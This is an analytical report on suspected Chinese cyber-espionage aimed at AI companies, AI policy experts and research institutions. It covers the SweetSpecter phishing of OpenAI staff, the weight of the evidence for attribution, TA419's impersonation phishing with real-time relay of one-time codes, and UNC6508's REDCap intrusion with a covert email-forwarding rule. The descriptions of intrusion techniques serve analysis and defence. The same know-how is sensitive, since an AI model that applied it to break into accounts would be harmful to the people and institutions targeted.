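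Chip controls could plausibly have made OpenAI's training methods more attractive to a thief, since better methods would partly make up for the chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy. But this explanation would fit a phishing campaign at almost any time since the controls began, so the date of this one doesn't support it. Even without the controls, OpenAI was a leading AI company, so Chinese developers would have had good reason to want its methods.

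## How the SweetSpecter activity was linked to China

In November 2023, six months before the hackers emailed OpenAI, Cisco Talos published the first report on SugarGh0st, the malware in those emails. The evidence linking the emails to China starts with that report. Over the following year, descriptions of the hackers changed from people who might speak Chinese to a "suspected China-based adversary", but the published evidence grew much less than the firmer wording suggests.

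### The first report on SugarGh0st

Talos was highly confident that SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT. A Chinese group called the C. Rufus Security Team developed Gh0st RAT, and its source code has been public since 2008, so anyone can adapt it. Malpedia's *Ghost RAT*, an entry in a malware catalogue, lists several Chinese espionage groups among the program's users, but also North Korea's Lazarus Group. The reports collected there range from a 2009 investigation of the GhostNet espionage network to coverage of criminals who mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The use of Gh0st RAT is therefore weak evidence of who is behind an attack.

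SugarGh0st is a better clue than the old code it is based on, because somebody had to modify that code. They changed how the malware communicates with its operators and what it looks for on an infected computer. Talos analysed a copy compiled on 23 August 2023, around the time the attacks probably began. But hackers can also share or sell modified versions, and nobody has established how many groups have this one.

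Talos found four samples, one of which was meant for Uzbekistan's foreign ministry. The other three contained documents in Korean: a forged Microsoft account notice, a copied news article about cryptocurrency and a guide to computer maintenance. Computers in South Korea had also tried to contact the hackers' servers.

In two of the decoy documents, Talos found names in simplified Chinese characters in the field that records who last modified the file. One means roughly "sing lightly, croon", and the other seems to be the name of a Chinese novelist. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China and Singapore, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones, so the names are modest evidence of a link to the mainland. However, such names are easy to fake, and these could have belonged to earlier owners of the files.

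Talos added that Chinese hackers had targeted Uzbekistan before and that the country's foreign ministry is the kind of target Chinese intelligence pursues. But other countries' intelligence services also have reason to target the ministry, and the Korean article on cryptocurrency would suit a thief at least as well as a spy. Talos had only low confidence that a Chinese-speaking hacker ran the campaign, and it did not formally assess whether the hacker worked for a government.

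### SneakyChef

In June 2024, five weeks after Proofpoint described the emails to OpenAI, Cisco Talos named the hackers behind the SugarGh0st attacks SneakyChef. Its confidence that they spoke Chinese rose from low to medium. By then Talos had seen decoy documents connected with Angola, India, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan. Some were scanned government papers that did not seem to be available online, so the hackers may have stolen them from earlier victims.

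A companion report by Cisco Talos added some technical evidence. The hackers used one email address to send at least 28 different attachments, some carrying SugarGh0st and others a new program, SpiceRAT. They started SpiceRAT through a legitimate Samsung program by replacing a helper file it loads with a malicious one. Hackers had used the same Samsung program in earlier campaigns with the malware PlugX, which analysts mostly associate with Chinese groups. The technique is fairly distinctive, but other hackers can copy it from a published report.

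Talos gave three reasons for its medium confidence: the language traces, the use of Gh0st RAT variants and the choice of targets. The third is less certain than it seems, because Talos inferred the targets mainly from the decoy documents and had only low confidence in that list. The targets are also better evidence of whose interests the hackers served than of what language they spoke. An interest in the foreign ministries of Angola, India and Central Asian states would suit Chinese intelligence and makes ordinary crime less likely, but another government could have had the same interest.

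### From "Chinese language" to "China-based"

UNK_SweetSpecter is Proofpoint's name for the activity cluster behind the emails to OpenAI. Proofpoint gives established groups a number and uses the prefix "UNK" for clusters that are still developing and that it has not observed enough to number.

The people behind the earlier SugarGh0st attacks, or others working closely with them, were likely responsible for these emails. Both campaigns used the same malware and nearly identical files. The shortcut file had many of the same hidden details as the ones Talos had found, including false timestamps, although a copycat could have reproduced these because Talos's files were public. The domain that controlled the malware in May 2024 had also briefly shared an internet address with a fake Google Drive domain from Talos's first report, and all the servers Proofpoint identified were on one hosting network.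 Unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an address, but the matching malware and files make a coincidence less likely.

The overlap links the emails to earlier attacks, but not directly to China. Proofpoint said it had found Chinese-language traces in the cluster's earlier campaigns, consistent with Talos's analysis, but had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution. It reported no such traces in the emails to OpenAI.

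Proofpoint's and Talos's findings may rest on some of the same evidence, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Proofpoint does not say whether its language traces came from different files than Talos's, and both firms thanked the same Yahoo security team.

In October 2024, OpenAI called the hackers a "suspected China-based adversary". This goes further than Proofpoint, which had linked them to the Chinese language but not to a location. OpenAI did not explain why it went further, or say whether the "credible source" that linked the ChatGPT accounts to SweetSpecter had also provided evidence of the hackers' location.

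OpenAI may have had good evidence of its own. A company can normally see the internet addresses its users connect from and the contact details they give when they sign up. The hackers' requests could also have contained clues. OpenAI's investigators used ChatGPT to translate some of the conversations, which implies that some were not in English, but OpenAI did not name the other language. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "China-based" reflects new evidence or a looser wording of what Talos and Proofpoint had already found.

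### Two meanings of SweetSpecter

A week after Proofpoint published its brief, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used nearly the same name for a piece of malware. In its report *Operation Diplomatic Specter* (2024), SweetSpecter is a backdoor that gives hackers lasting access to a computer. Unit 42 chose the name because the program resembles SugarGh0st. Proofpoint hasn't explained its own choice, but it probably made the same pun on sugar and ghosts. Unit 42 gave the group that used the backdoor the temporary name TGR-STA-0043.

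OpenAI seems to have combined findings from Talos and Unit 42. It wrote that SweetSpecter's earlier activity had reportedly focused on "political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia". The same phrase appears in the opening summary of Unit 42's report on TGR-STA-0043, which OpenAI's paragraph links to twice, so OpenAI almost certainly took its description of earlier targets from that report. OpenAI's statement that the adversary emerged in 2023 fits Talos's findings better, since Unit 42 traced its group back to at least late 2022.

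The description may still be roughly right. Talos's SneakyChef documents also concerned countries in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, as well as Latvia. But the sources OpenAI links to contain much stronger evidence of a link to China than anyone has published about the hackers who emailed OpenAI's employees.

Unit 42 had watched TGR-STA-0043 inside government victims' networks for more than a year. Over several months, the group's operators typed commands during nine-to-five working hours in China's time zone. They left Mandarin comments in their code and rented servers from Chinese providers, some of which accept payment only in yuan. They also used infrastructure that, according to Unit 42, only Chinese state hacking groups share. None of these clues would be conclusive alone, and Unit 42 warned that using tools popular with Chinese hackers doesn't prove a link to China. Together, the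 clues supported its high confidence that a single group was working on behalf of "Chinese state-aligned interests".

| Name | Who uses it | What it refers to | Published link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyChef | Cisco Talos | The hackers behind the SugarGh0st attacks | Medium confidence that they speak Chinese |
| UNK_SweetSpecter | Proofpoint | The activity cluster behind the emails to OpenAI | Chinese-language traces in earlier campaigns |
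| SweetSpecter | OpenAI | The hackers who emailed its employees | "Suspected China-based" |
| SweetSpecter | Unit 42 | A backdoor that resembles SugarGh0st | Used by TGR-STA-0043 |
| TGR-STA-0043, later Phantom Taurus | Unit 42 | A group that spies on governments | High confidence that it serves Chinese state-aligned interests |

SneakyChef and UNK_SweetSpecter are probably the same hackers, or at least overlapping groups. Talos links a fake Google Drive domain to SneakyChef, and Proofpoint links the same domain to UNK_SweetSpecter. Talos also observed the domain being used against OpenAI's staff. But neither firm has said that the two names refer to the same group. Talos cited Proofpoint's case as a sign of the "wider adoption" of SugarGh0st, which could mean that a second group uses the malware. Malpedia's *SneakyChef* entry lists no other names for the group.

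The connection to TGR-STA-0043 is much weaker. Unit 42 found that the group's SweetSpecter backdoor and SugarGh0st store settings in the same unusual part of Windows and label campaigns with a month and a year. Talos listed this storage location among the features that distinguish SugarGh0st from the original Gh0st RAT, so that similarity probably doesn't come from Gh0st RAT's public code. The two programs may share an author or supplier, but the same people don't necessarily operate both, because Chinese hacking groups often share malware.

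TGR-STA-0043 often got in through known flaws in email servers, whereas the SugarGh0st hackers sent phishing emails. None of the domains or internet addresses that Unit 42 listed for TGR-STA-0043 appears in Proofpoint's list for UNK_SweetSpecter.

FortiGuard Labs' *Sweet Specter*, a profile from the security company Fortinet, describes a single group that phished OpenAI's employees, used both SugarGh0st and the backdoors Unit 42 reported, and exploited the email server flaws. It says this group is believed to be affiliated with APT27, a well-known Chinese hacking group. Unit 42 had reported only that TGR-STA-0043 shared infrastructure with APT27. By combining activity reported under different names, the profile makes the link between the OpenAI emails and the Chinese state look far better supported than it is.

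### How strong the link is

The hackers who emailed OpenAI's staff probably spoke Chinese. The evidence that they worked for the Chinese government is much weaker, and consists mostly of their apparent interest in foreign ministries and AI, their use of a tool suited to spying, and the lack of any sign that they wanted money. No public report contains a formal assessment that a government directed them, and Proofpoint could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. The case therefore rates as "suspected" on the scale of evidence for a state link.

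Axios called SweetSpecter a "Chinese-speaking hacking group", which is close to the evidence. Many headlines after OpenAI's disclosure used "China-linked" instead. That term is vague enough to cover a Chinese-speaking freelancer, but many readers will take it to mean the Chinese state.

The most plausible alternative to a government team is a freelancer or contractor working for a company or hoping to find a buyer later. A non-Chinese group is less likely, because it would have had to leave Chinese traces in several campaigns, by accident or on purpose.

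According to Fiegerman, the Chinese government has repeatedly denied American allegations that organisations in China carry out cyberattacks and has accused outside parties of smear campaigns. This denial is general and includes no evidence about the emails to OpenAI. In December 2024, RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, quoted a more specific Chinese embassy statement about other hacking allegations. The embassy accused the United States of "inserting foreign-language strings, including Chinese" to mislead investigators.

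If the hackers planted language clues as a false flag, that would undermine the names in the decoy documents Talos described as evidence. It would not explain why the hackers spent months pursuing foreign ministries in Asia and Africa. No one has published evidence of a false flag in this case, but the possibility is a good reason not to base the attribution on language alone.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

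Later research has strengthened the attribution of TGR-STA-0043, but not that of the OpenAI emails. In September 2025, Unit 42 announced that it had enough evidence to give the group a permanent name, Phantom Taurus. It listed the SweetSpecter backdoor among the group's tools and described attacks on governments and telecommunications companies in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. It did not mention OpenAI, SugarGh0st or SneakyChef.

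The most recent campaign possibly linked to SneakyChef is SilkParasite. The Times of Central Asia's *SilkParasite Cyberespionage Campaign Targets Central Asian Governments* (2026) reported that the security company Bitdefender had found malicious documents tailored to government targets in all five Central Asian states and Georgia. Bitdefender linked the campaign to Chinese cyberespionage with medium confidence. According to Cyber Security News, Bitdefender's evidence included an overlap with SpiceRAT, the program that SneakyChef had sent alongside SugarGh0st. The overlap could mean that SneakyChef was still active or that another group had obtained its tools. The reported targets were governments, so the campaign is not further evidence of an interest in AI.

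### What would settle the matter

Talos and Proofpoint could clear up part of the confusion by saying whether they track the same hackers. To connect those hackers with Phantom Taurus, analysts would need evidence such as SugarGh0st communicating with the same server as a backdoor Unit 42 discovered. Unit 42 found this kind of link between the two new backdoors it discovered and a copy of Gh0st RAT, but it has not reported one for SugarGh0st.

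Records from the hosting company might show who rented the servers, and OpenAI's account records might show where the hackers worked from, but neither would necessarily identify an employer. Proof of a state link would require evidence of who gave the hackers their orders, paid them or received any files they stole. That evidence could come from intercepted messages, a seized server, a prosecution or a leak from a contractor. Stolen files are the least promising lead in OpenAI's case, because the hackers probably never obtained any.

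## Hackers posing as AI insiders to reach US policy experts, 2025 to 2026

In February and July 2026, hackers posing as well-known people wrote to American experts on AI policy, hoping to get into their email and documents. Proofpoint, which had also described the 2024 emails to OpenAI's staff, calls the group TA419 and considers it aligned with China. The hackers used the name of an Anthropic employee, but none of the known targets worked for an AI developer. They study AI policy or advise on it.

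Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility*, published on 1 October 2026, was the first public report on TA419, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026). The group had been trying to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025.

### The invitations

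The earliest reported message about AI dates from February 2026. The hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) gives the subject line as "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". Claude is Anthropic's AI model, and *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes the American military's use of it as highly controversial at the time. An analyst who followed the dispute could easily have believed the company wanted an outside opinion. Press accounts name neither the employee nor the think tank.

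On 8 July, the group started writing as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House's science and technology office. It later switched to impersonating Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert formerly at the State Department. (Stan mistakenly gives her first name as Caroline.) The emails invited recipients to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains.

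Former officials are convenient to impersonate. They know many people in the field, they often take on outside projects, and nobody expects them to write from a government address.

One recipient was Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story. He received an email, apparently from Parker, inviting him to join a new AI policy project. He told Reuters it felt "slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field about it and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker said Engler was one of two people she knew of who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

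The first emails were polite invitations with no malicious links, so email filters, which mostly look for harmful links and files, had little reason to block them. The hackers sent a link only to people who replied, who had already decided the sender was genuine. This also limited what investigators could learn, since an expert who ignored the invitation would never have received the link.

### How the false login page worked

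The link took the target through several redirects to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The page listed documents that seemed related to the invitation. When the target tried to open one, a Microsoft login window appeared. It looked like a separate browser window but was part of the hackers' page.

Phishing pages that only record passwords often don't get hackers into an account, because many organisations also require a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code from the user's phone. TA419's page relayed both the password and the code to Microsoft's real login service in real time. Microsoft accepted them and issued a session cookie, which the hackers' server kept so they could use the account without logging in again. Security companies call this method adversary-in-the-middle phishing.

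A one-time code can't prevent this, because it shows only that the person logging in has the right phone, not which website they are typing the code into. Codes often expire within a minute, but relaying one takes only a second or two. According to Mascellino, the login also passes the additional checks an employer can set for its accounts. TA419 had added its own software, which followed each login as it happened and chose the option to stay signed in so that the stolen session would last longer.

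Proofpoint recommended passkeys, which stop a relay. A passkey consists of two matching cryptographic keys. The website holds one, and the other, the private key, stays on the user's phone or computer, or in a password manager. When the user logs in, the website sends a random number, and the user's device signs it with the private key. The browser compares web addresses exactly and lets a passkey work only at the address it belongs to. Because TA419's page was at the hackers' address, the browser would not have used the Microsoft passkey there, regardless of what the fake window displayed. The user also types no code that the hackers could pass on.

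The hackers can get around a passkey by steering the target towards logging in with a password and a code, if the account still accepts them. A passkey also doesn't protect a cookie that malware copies from an infected computer after the login.

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in, possibly begun with the same kind of relay, in which the intruder used one stolen session to reach several other services and list sensitive files on OneDrive and SharePoint, where organisations keep shared documents. In another case, Microsoft found that stolen sessions stopped working after about 30 days if the hackers did not actively maintain them. Neither case involved TA419, but they indicate what the group could have done with a policy expert's account, including copying years of email within a month.

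The account would also have helped the hackers reach other people, because a message from an expert's real address, perhaps continuing a real conversation, is much harder to recognise as fake than an email from someone claiming to be Lynne Parker. Nobody has reported that TA419 used an account this way.

### How far the hackers got

Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting involved fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. The true number could be higher, because a security company mainly sees the email of its own customers. Parker knows of two recipients, but Proofpoint may already have counted both.

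Engler noticed the deception, but it is not publicly known whether the hackers got into anyone's account. Otto notes that Proofpoint's report did not identify victims or say whether any accounts had been compromised. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays another outlet's story, says specialists had found no confirmation of a successful break-in. That does not rule one out, and the article is too far removed from Proofpoint to be strong evidence.

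The hackers evidently knew how their method worked once somebody replied, and Proofpoint described the login page in detail, but neither fact means that a target used the page. Analysts can reply to a suspicious email themselves or open the link in a safe environment.

The accounts also differ on whether the hackers sent malware. Stan writes that later messages carried infected files or tried to trick people into giving up their passwords, and InternetUA also mentions a malicious document. The more detailed accounts by Markovic, Otto and Mascellino describe only the link to the fake login page. The fake OneDrive folder did contain documents, which may have caused the confusion. Alternatively, some targets may have received files that the other journalists did not mention.

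### The evidence for a link to China

According to The Express Tribune, Proofpoint attributed the activity to a Chinese group based on the types of malware, the infrastructure behind the attacks, and a choice of targets that matches the priorities of Chinese intelligence.

The first is hard to assess because the AI campaigns, as Markovic, Otto and Mascellino describe them, put no malware on the target's computer. Reuters may have used "malware" loosely to mean the software behind the login page. That software was a modified version of an open-source tool that anyone can download, so it would be weak evidence of nationality. Proofpoint may also have relied on malware from other TA419 campaigns.

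Markovic quotes Proofpoint's analyst Mark Kelly as saying that TA419 consistently hides its servers behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The group usually registers its domains through NameSilo and gives them names that suggest file sharing or cloud services. These public details help analysts connect one TA419 campaign to the next, but they are less useful for locating the group, because criminals and spies from any country can buy the same services.

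The choice of targets is the most persuasive of the three. The group has pursued people who work on defence, national security, energy and foreign policy in the United States and Japan. It also registered domains resembling those of the Heritage Foundation (an American think tank), the World Economic Forum and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, which handles Japan's relations with Taiwan in the absence of an embassy. An interest in Japan's dealings with Taiwan fits China better than Russia or North Korea, although those two countries also spy on American and Japanese defence experts.

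Hackers from countries other than China also use false identities. An alert from the law firm Paul Hastings describes Iranian hackers who pose as journalists or scholars to get information from foreign policy experts, and a North Korean group, Kimsuky, that poses as reporters to steal logins from think tanks and academics. Without other evidence, the invitations to AI experts could have come from any of several countries.

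The evidence for a state link falls in the third grade of the scale, an assessment by a security firm, although press accounts don't report how confident Proofpoint was. It is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the 2024 emails to OpenAI, because Proofpoint has given TA419 a number, as it does with established groups, but had not given UNK_SweetSpecter one.

The label "China-aligned" does not specify who employs the hackers. Otto points out that Proofpoint's report does not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. But Markovic's headline calls the hackers "Chinese spies", and InternetUA writes that, according to Proofpoint, the Chinese government supports the group. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters.

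### Policy or technology

Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The word "alone" allows for an interest in technology as well, but Stan omits it and reports that the targeting showed a concern with American policy rather than a desire to steal technology. According to Mascellino, Proofpoint believes that the campaigns likely help Chinese intelligence follow American AI policy and regulation, and regards them as an extension of the group's older interest in defence and foreign policy.

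The hackers' choice of targets supports this reading. Proofpoint described them as "experts working on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy". Such people rarely have access to model weights, source code or unpublished training methods. Their accounts are more likely to contain drafts of papers, comments on proposed rules, notes from private meetings and correspondence with officials. Engler, for example, is a former White House official who now runs a university centre, and would be an unlikely target for hackers who wanted to learn how to train a language model.

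The hackers' use of Anthropic's name also suggests that they were not after the company's technology. If they had been, they would have had more reason to write to its employees than to pose as one. In February they used the company's name to appear credible, so that an outsider would answer.

The wording of the invitations is weaker evidence of what the hackers wanted, as it was with the emails to OpenAI, because an expert on export controls is likely to answer a message about export controls whatever the sender's aim. But the hackers repeatedly chose recipients who worked on AI policy.

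The hackers may have wanted more than information about policy. They also wrote to law firms, and a lawyer who advises technology companies on export controls may hold confidential descriptions of their products. The group's wider targets include defence contractors, which have both valuable technology and staff who know about defence policy. The February email concerned the military use of an AI model. An analyst's files on that subject could help a foreign army understand how American forces use AI, which is neither policy in the narrow sense nor the technology itself.

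Proofpoint's visibility is also incomplete, so it might not know if TA419 had written to engineers at AI laboratories that are not its customers. The hackers might also have wanted the policy experts' accounts mainly as a way to reach people at the laboratories, some of whom correspond with think tanks. There is no public evidence for either possibility, so they are reasons to keep the word "alone" in Proofpoint's sentence, but not to reject the firm's interpretation.

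Another difficulty is that Proofpoint used the choice of targets both to connect the group to China and to infer what the group wanted. If the hackers were not Chinese, they would probably still be interested in American AI policy, but their purpose would be less clear. Other governments would like early notice of American export controls, and so would companies that buy or sell chips.

If China's government learned of a new US export rule in advance, it could tell Chinese companies to buy chips before the rule took effect, or prepare countermeasures. Knowing which US officials disagree about a proposal, and what compromise they would accept, would help it negotiate. Much of this information never appears in public documents, but officials discuss it with outside experts whose advice they want. Those experts may also have weaker protection against hacking than the officials, particularly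 if they work for a small think tank.

Parker told Reuters that the United States and China were competing over AI, and that it was "not surprising" if the hackers were trying to learn about people's AI policy plans.

### The Moolenaar emails and other approaches

A year earlier, a different group, which Proofpoint calls TA415, had used a similar deception against experts on trade and China policy. In July 2025, its hackers posed as the US-China Business Council and invited targets to a supposed closed-door briefing on US relations with China and Taiwan. In further campaigns that July and August, they posed as John Moolenaar, the congressman who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The recipients worked in government, at think tanks and at universities.

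SecurityWeek reported that the emails in Moolenaar's name asked for views on proposed sanctions against China and told recipients that their "insights are essential". The hackers sent the emails a few days before American and Chinese officials met in Sweden. According to The Hacker News (2025), Proofpoint thought Chinese state-sponsored hackers were likely gathering intelligence.

The main technical difference is that TA415 used malware to try to control the target's computer, while TA419 sought access to the target's online account. SecurityWeek reported that the TA415 emails Proofpoint analysed linked to a password-protected archive containing a shortcut file. Opening the shortcut started the infection and displayed a harmless document as a distraction. TA419's method puts no malicious program on the computer for security software to find. But a passkey would have blocked that method, though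 not TA415's malware.

The link to the Chinese state is firmer in the Moolenaar case. The malware is associated with APT41, a group that analysts have long believed is backed by China's Ministry of State Security, and the House committee blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the malware could have given the hackers deep access to the targets' organisations. As with TA419, it is unclear whether anyone fell for the emails.

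Proofpoint tracks TA415 and TA419 separately, and there is no public evidence that they work together. But their similarities make it more plausible that TA419 wanted information about policy. TA415 also asked its targets to comment on a policy document, and those targets were trade and sanctions experts, who had even less AI technology to steal. By 2026, AI export controls had become an important part of relations between the two countries, so a service that already spied on trade experts would have had good reason to spy on AI experts too.

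Spies can also try to buy this kind of knowledge instead of hacking to get it. According to a New York Times article of 9 May, summarised by the Washington think tank FDD (2026), someone claiming to work for a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting emailed a member of Moolenaar's committee staff and offered to pay for his insights. He told his supervisors, and the committee let him continue the correspondence to learn more about suspected Chinese espionage methods. FDD says that Chinese intelligence operations increasingly use fake consulting firms to approach Americans with current or past access to sensitive information. A paid contact can explain what officials are thinking, including things they have never written down, but the person approached may report the offer, as this staff member did.

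## Intrusions into universities and research institutes that hold AI work

From September 2023 to November 2025, a hacking group that Google calls UNC6508 and links to China stole passwords and email from medical, academic and military research institutions in the United States and Canada. Artificial intelligence was one of the subjects the group searched for. Google first mentioned the group in February 2026, in a broader report on attacks against the defence sector, according to The Next Web's *A built-in Google Workspace feature became a Chinese espionage group's favourite exfiltration* (2026). The full account followed in June, in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026).

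TA419 also wrote to university staff, but it tried to deceive its targets one at a time, whereas UNC6508 took over systems that a whole institution shared.

### From a research database to everyone's email

The hackers got in through REDCap, web software for building surveys and databases in medical research. *A hidden hand in the research lab*, from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, describes REDCap as the tool used in nearly every clinical trial and public health study in the country.

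Google could not establish how the group broke into the REDCap servers, but old software is a likely explanation. REDCap lets administrators keep earlier versions running next to the current one, so an institution could install a patched version and still be exposed through an old one. Google saw the group probing several institutions' servers for versions with known flaws. CyberScoop reported in *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* that REDCap received several patches in 2023 for critical flaws that let outsiders run commands on a server.

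Google describes in detail one intrusion at a medical research university it does not name. The hackers entered in September 2023 and searched the server for stored passwords. Three months later they installed custom malware, INFINITERED, by altering some of REDCap's files. The malware recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in and hid them in REDCap's database for the hackers to collect. It also let the hackers run commands and download files. Whenever an administrator upgraded REDCap, the malware copied itself into the new version.

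More than a year after the break-in, the hackers used passwords from REDCap to get into an administrator account for the university's wider systems. Whitsell and colleagues mention "overlapping credentials", which presumably means somebody used the same password in both places. They recommend a second proof of identity for administrator accounts, which would probably have stopped anyone who had only the password.

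From then on, the hackers didn't need malware to steal email. Google Workspace, the university's email and document service, lets administrators write "content compliance rules", which check messages for chosen words and can forward copies. Organisations use them, for example, to stop confidential data from leaving. The hackers created a rule called "Patroit", apparently a misspelling of "Patriot", with nearly 150 keywords, search terms and email addresses. When a message matched, the service sent a blind copy to a Gmail account that the hackers controlled, without the sender or recipient noticing. By default, such a rule covers every user in the part of the organisation it applies to.

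The Next Web notes that the copying caused no unusual network traffic because the email service was working as designed. The hackers also connected through American internet addresses, including that of a hijacked Asus router. An administrator who thought to open the list of rules could have seen "Patroit" there.

### What the search terms say about AI

The "Patroit" rule is unusually direct evidence of what the hackers wanted, because UNC6508 wrote its list for its own use and had little reason to expect anyone else to read it. In the phishing cases, analysts had to infer the hackers' aims from their choice of recipients and from messages written to appeal to those recipients.

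Google sorted the terms into geo-strategic policy, military strategy, medical research and advanced technology, which includes AI and uncrewed vehicles. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* also lists offensive cyber research, naval assets, diplomatic bodies and military command units among the subjects. Google has not said how many of the terms concerned AI.

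Defence made up a large part of the list. Luke McNamara, deputy chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told The Register that some terms matched any email to or from a big defence company, while others matched the addresses of particular people at smaller ones (Lyons, 2026, *PRC-linked spies hid inside medical and military networks*). Google has not named an AI developer among the targets.

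The other search terms on the list suggest that the hackers were mainly interested in military uses of AI. Patrick Whitsell, who co-wrote Google's report, told Cybersecurity Dive that the group was after technology such as "autonomous defense and uncrewed vehicle systems". Hackers who wanted to train better language models would have had more reason to search for the names of AI laboratories or training techniques. The list may include such terms, but nobody has reported any.

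McNamara offered two possible explanations for why the hackers looked for material on drones at a medical university, according to The Executive Brief's *Google says PRC-linked UNC6508 used InfiniteRed malware and a “Patroit” email rule*, a summary of the interview. The hackers may have had orders to collect material on a range of national security subjects and pasted the same list into every victim's system, including victims outside medicine. Or they may have expected medical researchers who work with the military to discuss these subjects by email. If they reused one list, the AI terms are some evidence of their general orders but very little evidence of why they chose this university.

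### The victims and the stolen material

Google won't say how many organisations the group broke into, but it found INFINITERED at "multiple" organisations in the United States and Canada and notified all of them. They include hospitals, academic centres, military health institutions, professional advocacy groups and health regulators, and together they spend billions of dollars on research. Whitsell told CyberScoop that the known victims are probably a fraction of the total and that several suspected break-ins were still under investigation.

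Google describes the victims' research as medicine and public health, from drug discovery to the health of military personnel. Some victims very likely use AI in that work, but Google does not identify any as a centre of AI research. Headlines such as *Chinese Hackers Targeting AI, Cyber and National Defense Research* (Alger, 2026) can suggest otherwise. They follow the full title of Google's report, in which the group was "pursuing" AI research. That accurately describes the group's aims, but it doesn't mean the hackers broke into an AI institute.

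The hackers obtained login details and emails. Google calls the forwarded messages a "continuous stream" but has not said how many there were or whether any concerned AI. The messages can't cover the whole 26 months of the intrusion, because the hackers added the forwarding rule more than a year after they got in. One search term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province starting in July 2025. If the hackers included it because of the outbreak, they were still writing or revising the list of search terms that summer.

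INFINITERED could also query the databases behind REDCap, which often hold clinical data. Such data would be useful for training medical AI, but Google does not report that the hackers took any.

Lyons and SecurityWeek report that Google discovered the campaign in early 2025, while CyberScoop reports late 2025. Google may have found the group at one victim early in the year and at the university only in November, when the activity there ended.

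### The evidence for a link to China

Google has "high confidence" that a single activity cluster, UNC6508, carried out the intrusions, because they share infrastructure and malware and have similar victims. Google links the cluster to China on other evidence and does not state a level of confidence for that link.

The evidence linking the group to China is mostly the list of search terms. Google judged that the group's priorities match China's strategic interests and the past targets of Chinese state-sponsored spying. American operations in the Indo-Pacific would interest China more than they would most countries, though they would also interest Russia and North Korea. Chikungunya points more specifically to China because of the outbreak in Guangdong, but the virus also circulates in many other countries. The group hid its location by routing traffic through hijacked routers and other devices,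 as Chinese groups now often do.

This evidence makes a Chinese intelligence customer the most likely explanation, and the case belongs in the third grade of the scale, an assessment by a security firm. Some press accounts go further, with Lyons calling the hackers "Chinese government spies" and CyberScoop writing that they work at the behest of China's government. Google uses the vaguer term "PRC-nexus". The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026).

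### The Roundcube campaign

In May 2026, Proofpoint noticed a different group attacking American and Canadian universities through Roundcube, an open-source webmail program. Proofpoint's *One Email Closer to the Edge* names the activity cluster UNK_MassTraction. The targets were in physics and engineering departments, and Proofpoint does not mention AI researchers among them.

The hackers sent messages that looked like marketing or spam. Opening one in an outdated version of Roundcube was enough to run a hidden script. The script stole passwords, session cookies and the data used for two-step logins. It then exploited another flaw to install a backdoor on the mail server, from which the hackers could probably move further into the university's network.

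Proofpoint had identified fewer than ten affected universities by July and estimated the true number at a few dozen, according to CyberScoop's *Suspected Chinese espionage group used a Roundcube exploit chain*. Proofpoint found victims partly by scanning the internet for servers that carried the backdoor.

It's hard to tell from the targets what the hackers wanted. Proofpoint saw a focus on professors and administrators in departments with national security ties, or in astrophysics and particle physics. But it thought the hackers had probably picked these departments because they all ran vulnerable versions of Roundcube. The individual recipients may not have mattered, since one opened email was enough to reach the server.

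Greg Lesnewich, a researcher at Proofpoint, told CyberScoop that the firm had no data on what the hackers stole, because it sees only the first email. He said the engineering targets fit China's strategic initiatives. In The Next Web's *Suspected Chinese spies are raiding university mailboxes via a Roundcube flaw*, he calls the choice of targets consistent with Chinese intelligence priorities. This argument is weaker if the hackers targeted whoever ran outdated software.

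Proofpoint calls the group "likely" China-aligned partly because some emails passed through a covert network that several China-aligned groups probably share, and because earlier messages contained traces of Chinese. The backdoor, VShell, is weaker evidence because anyone can download it.

Engineering departments often employ people who work on machine learning, so the hackers may have read some AI researchers' email, but there is no evidence that they were looking for those researchers' messages. The only reported connection with AI is that the script was probably written with help from a language model, which doesn't show what information the hackers wanted.

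### Universities and company laboratories

The Roundcube case shows how exposed academic email can be. In June 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told users to install updates that Roundcube had just published (*Roundcube security advisory (AV25-309)*, 2025). In February 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw that the hackers used against the servers as one known to be exploited. Some departments were still running vulnerable versions in May.

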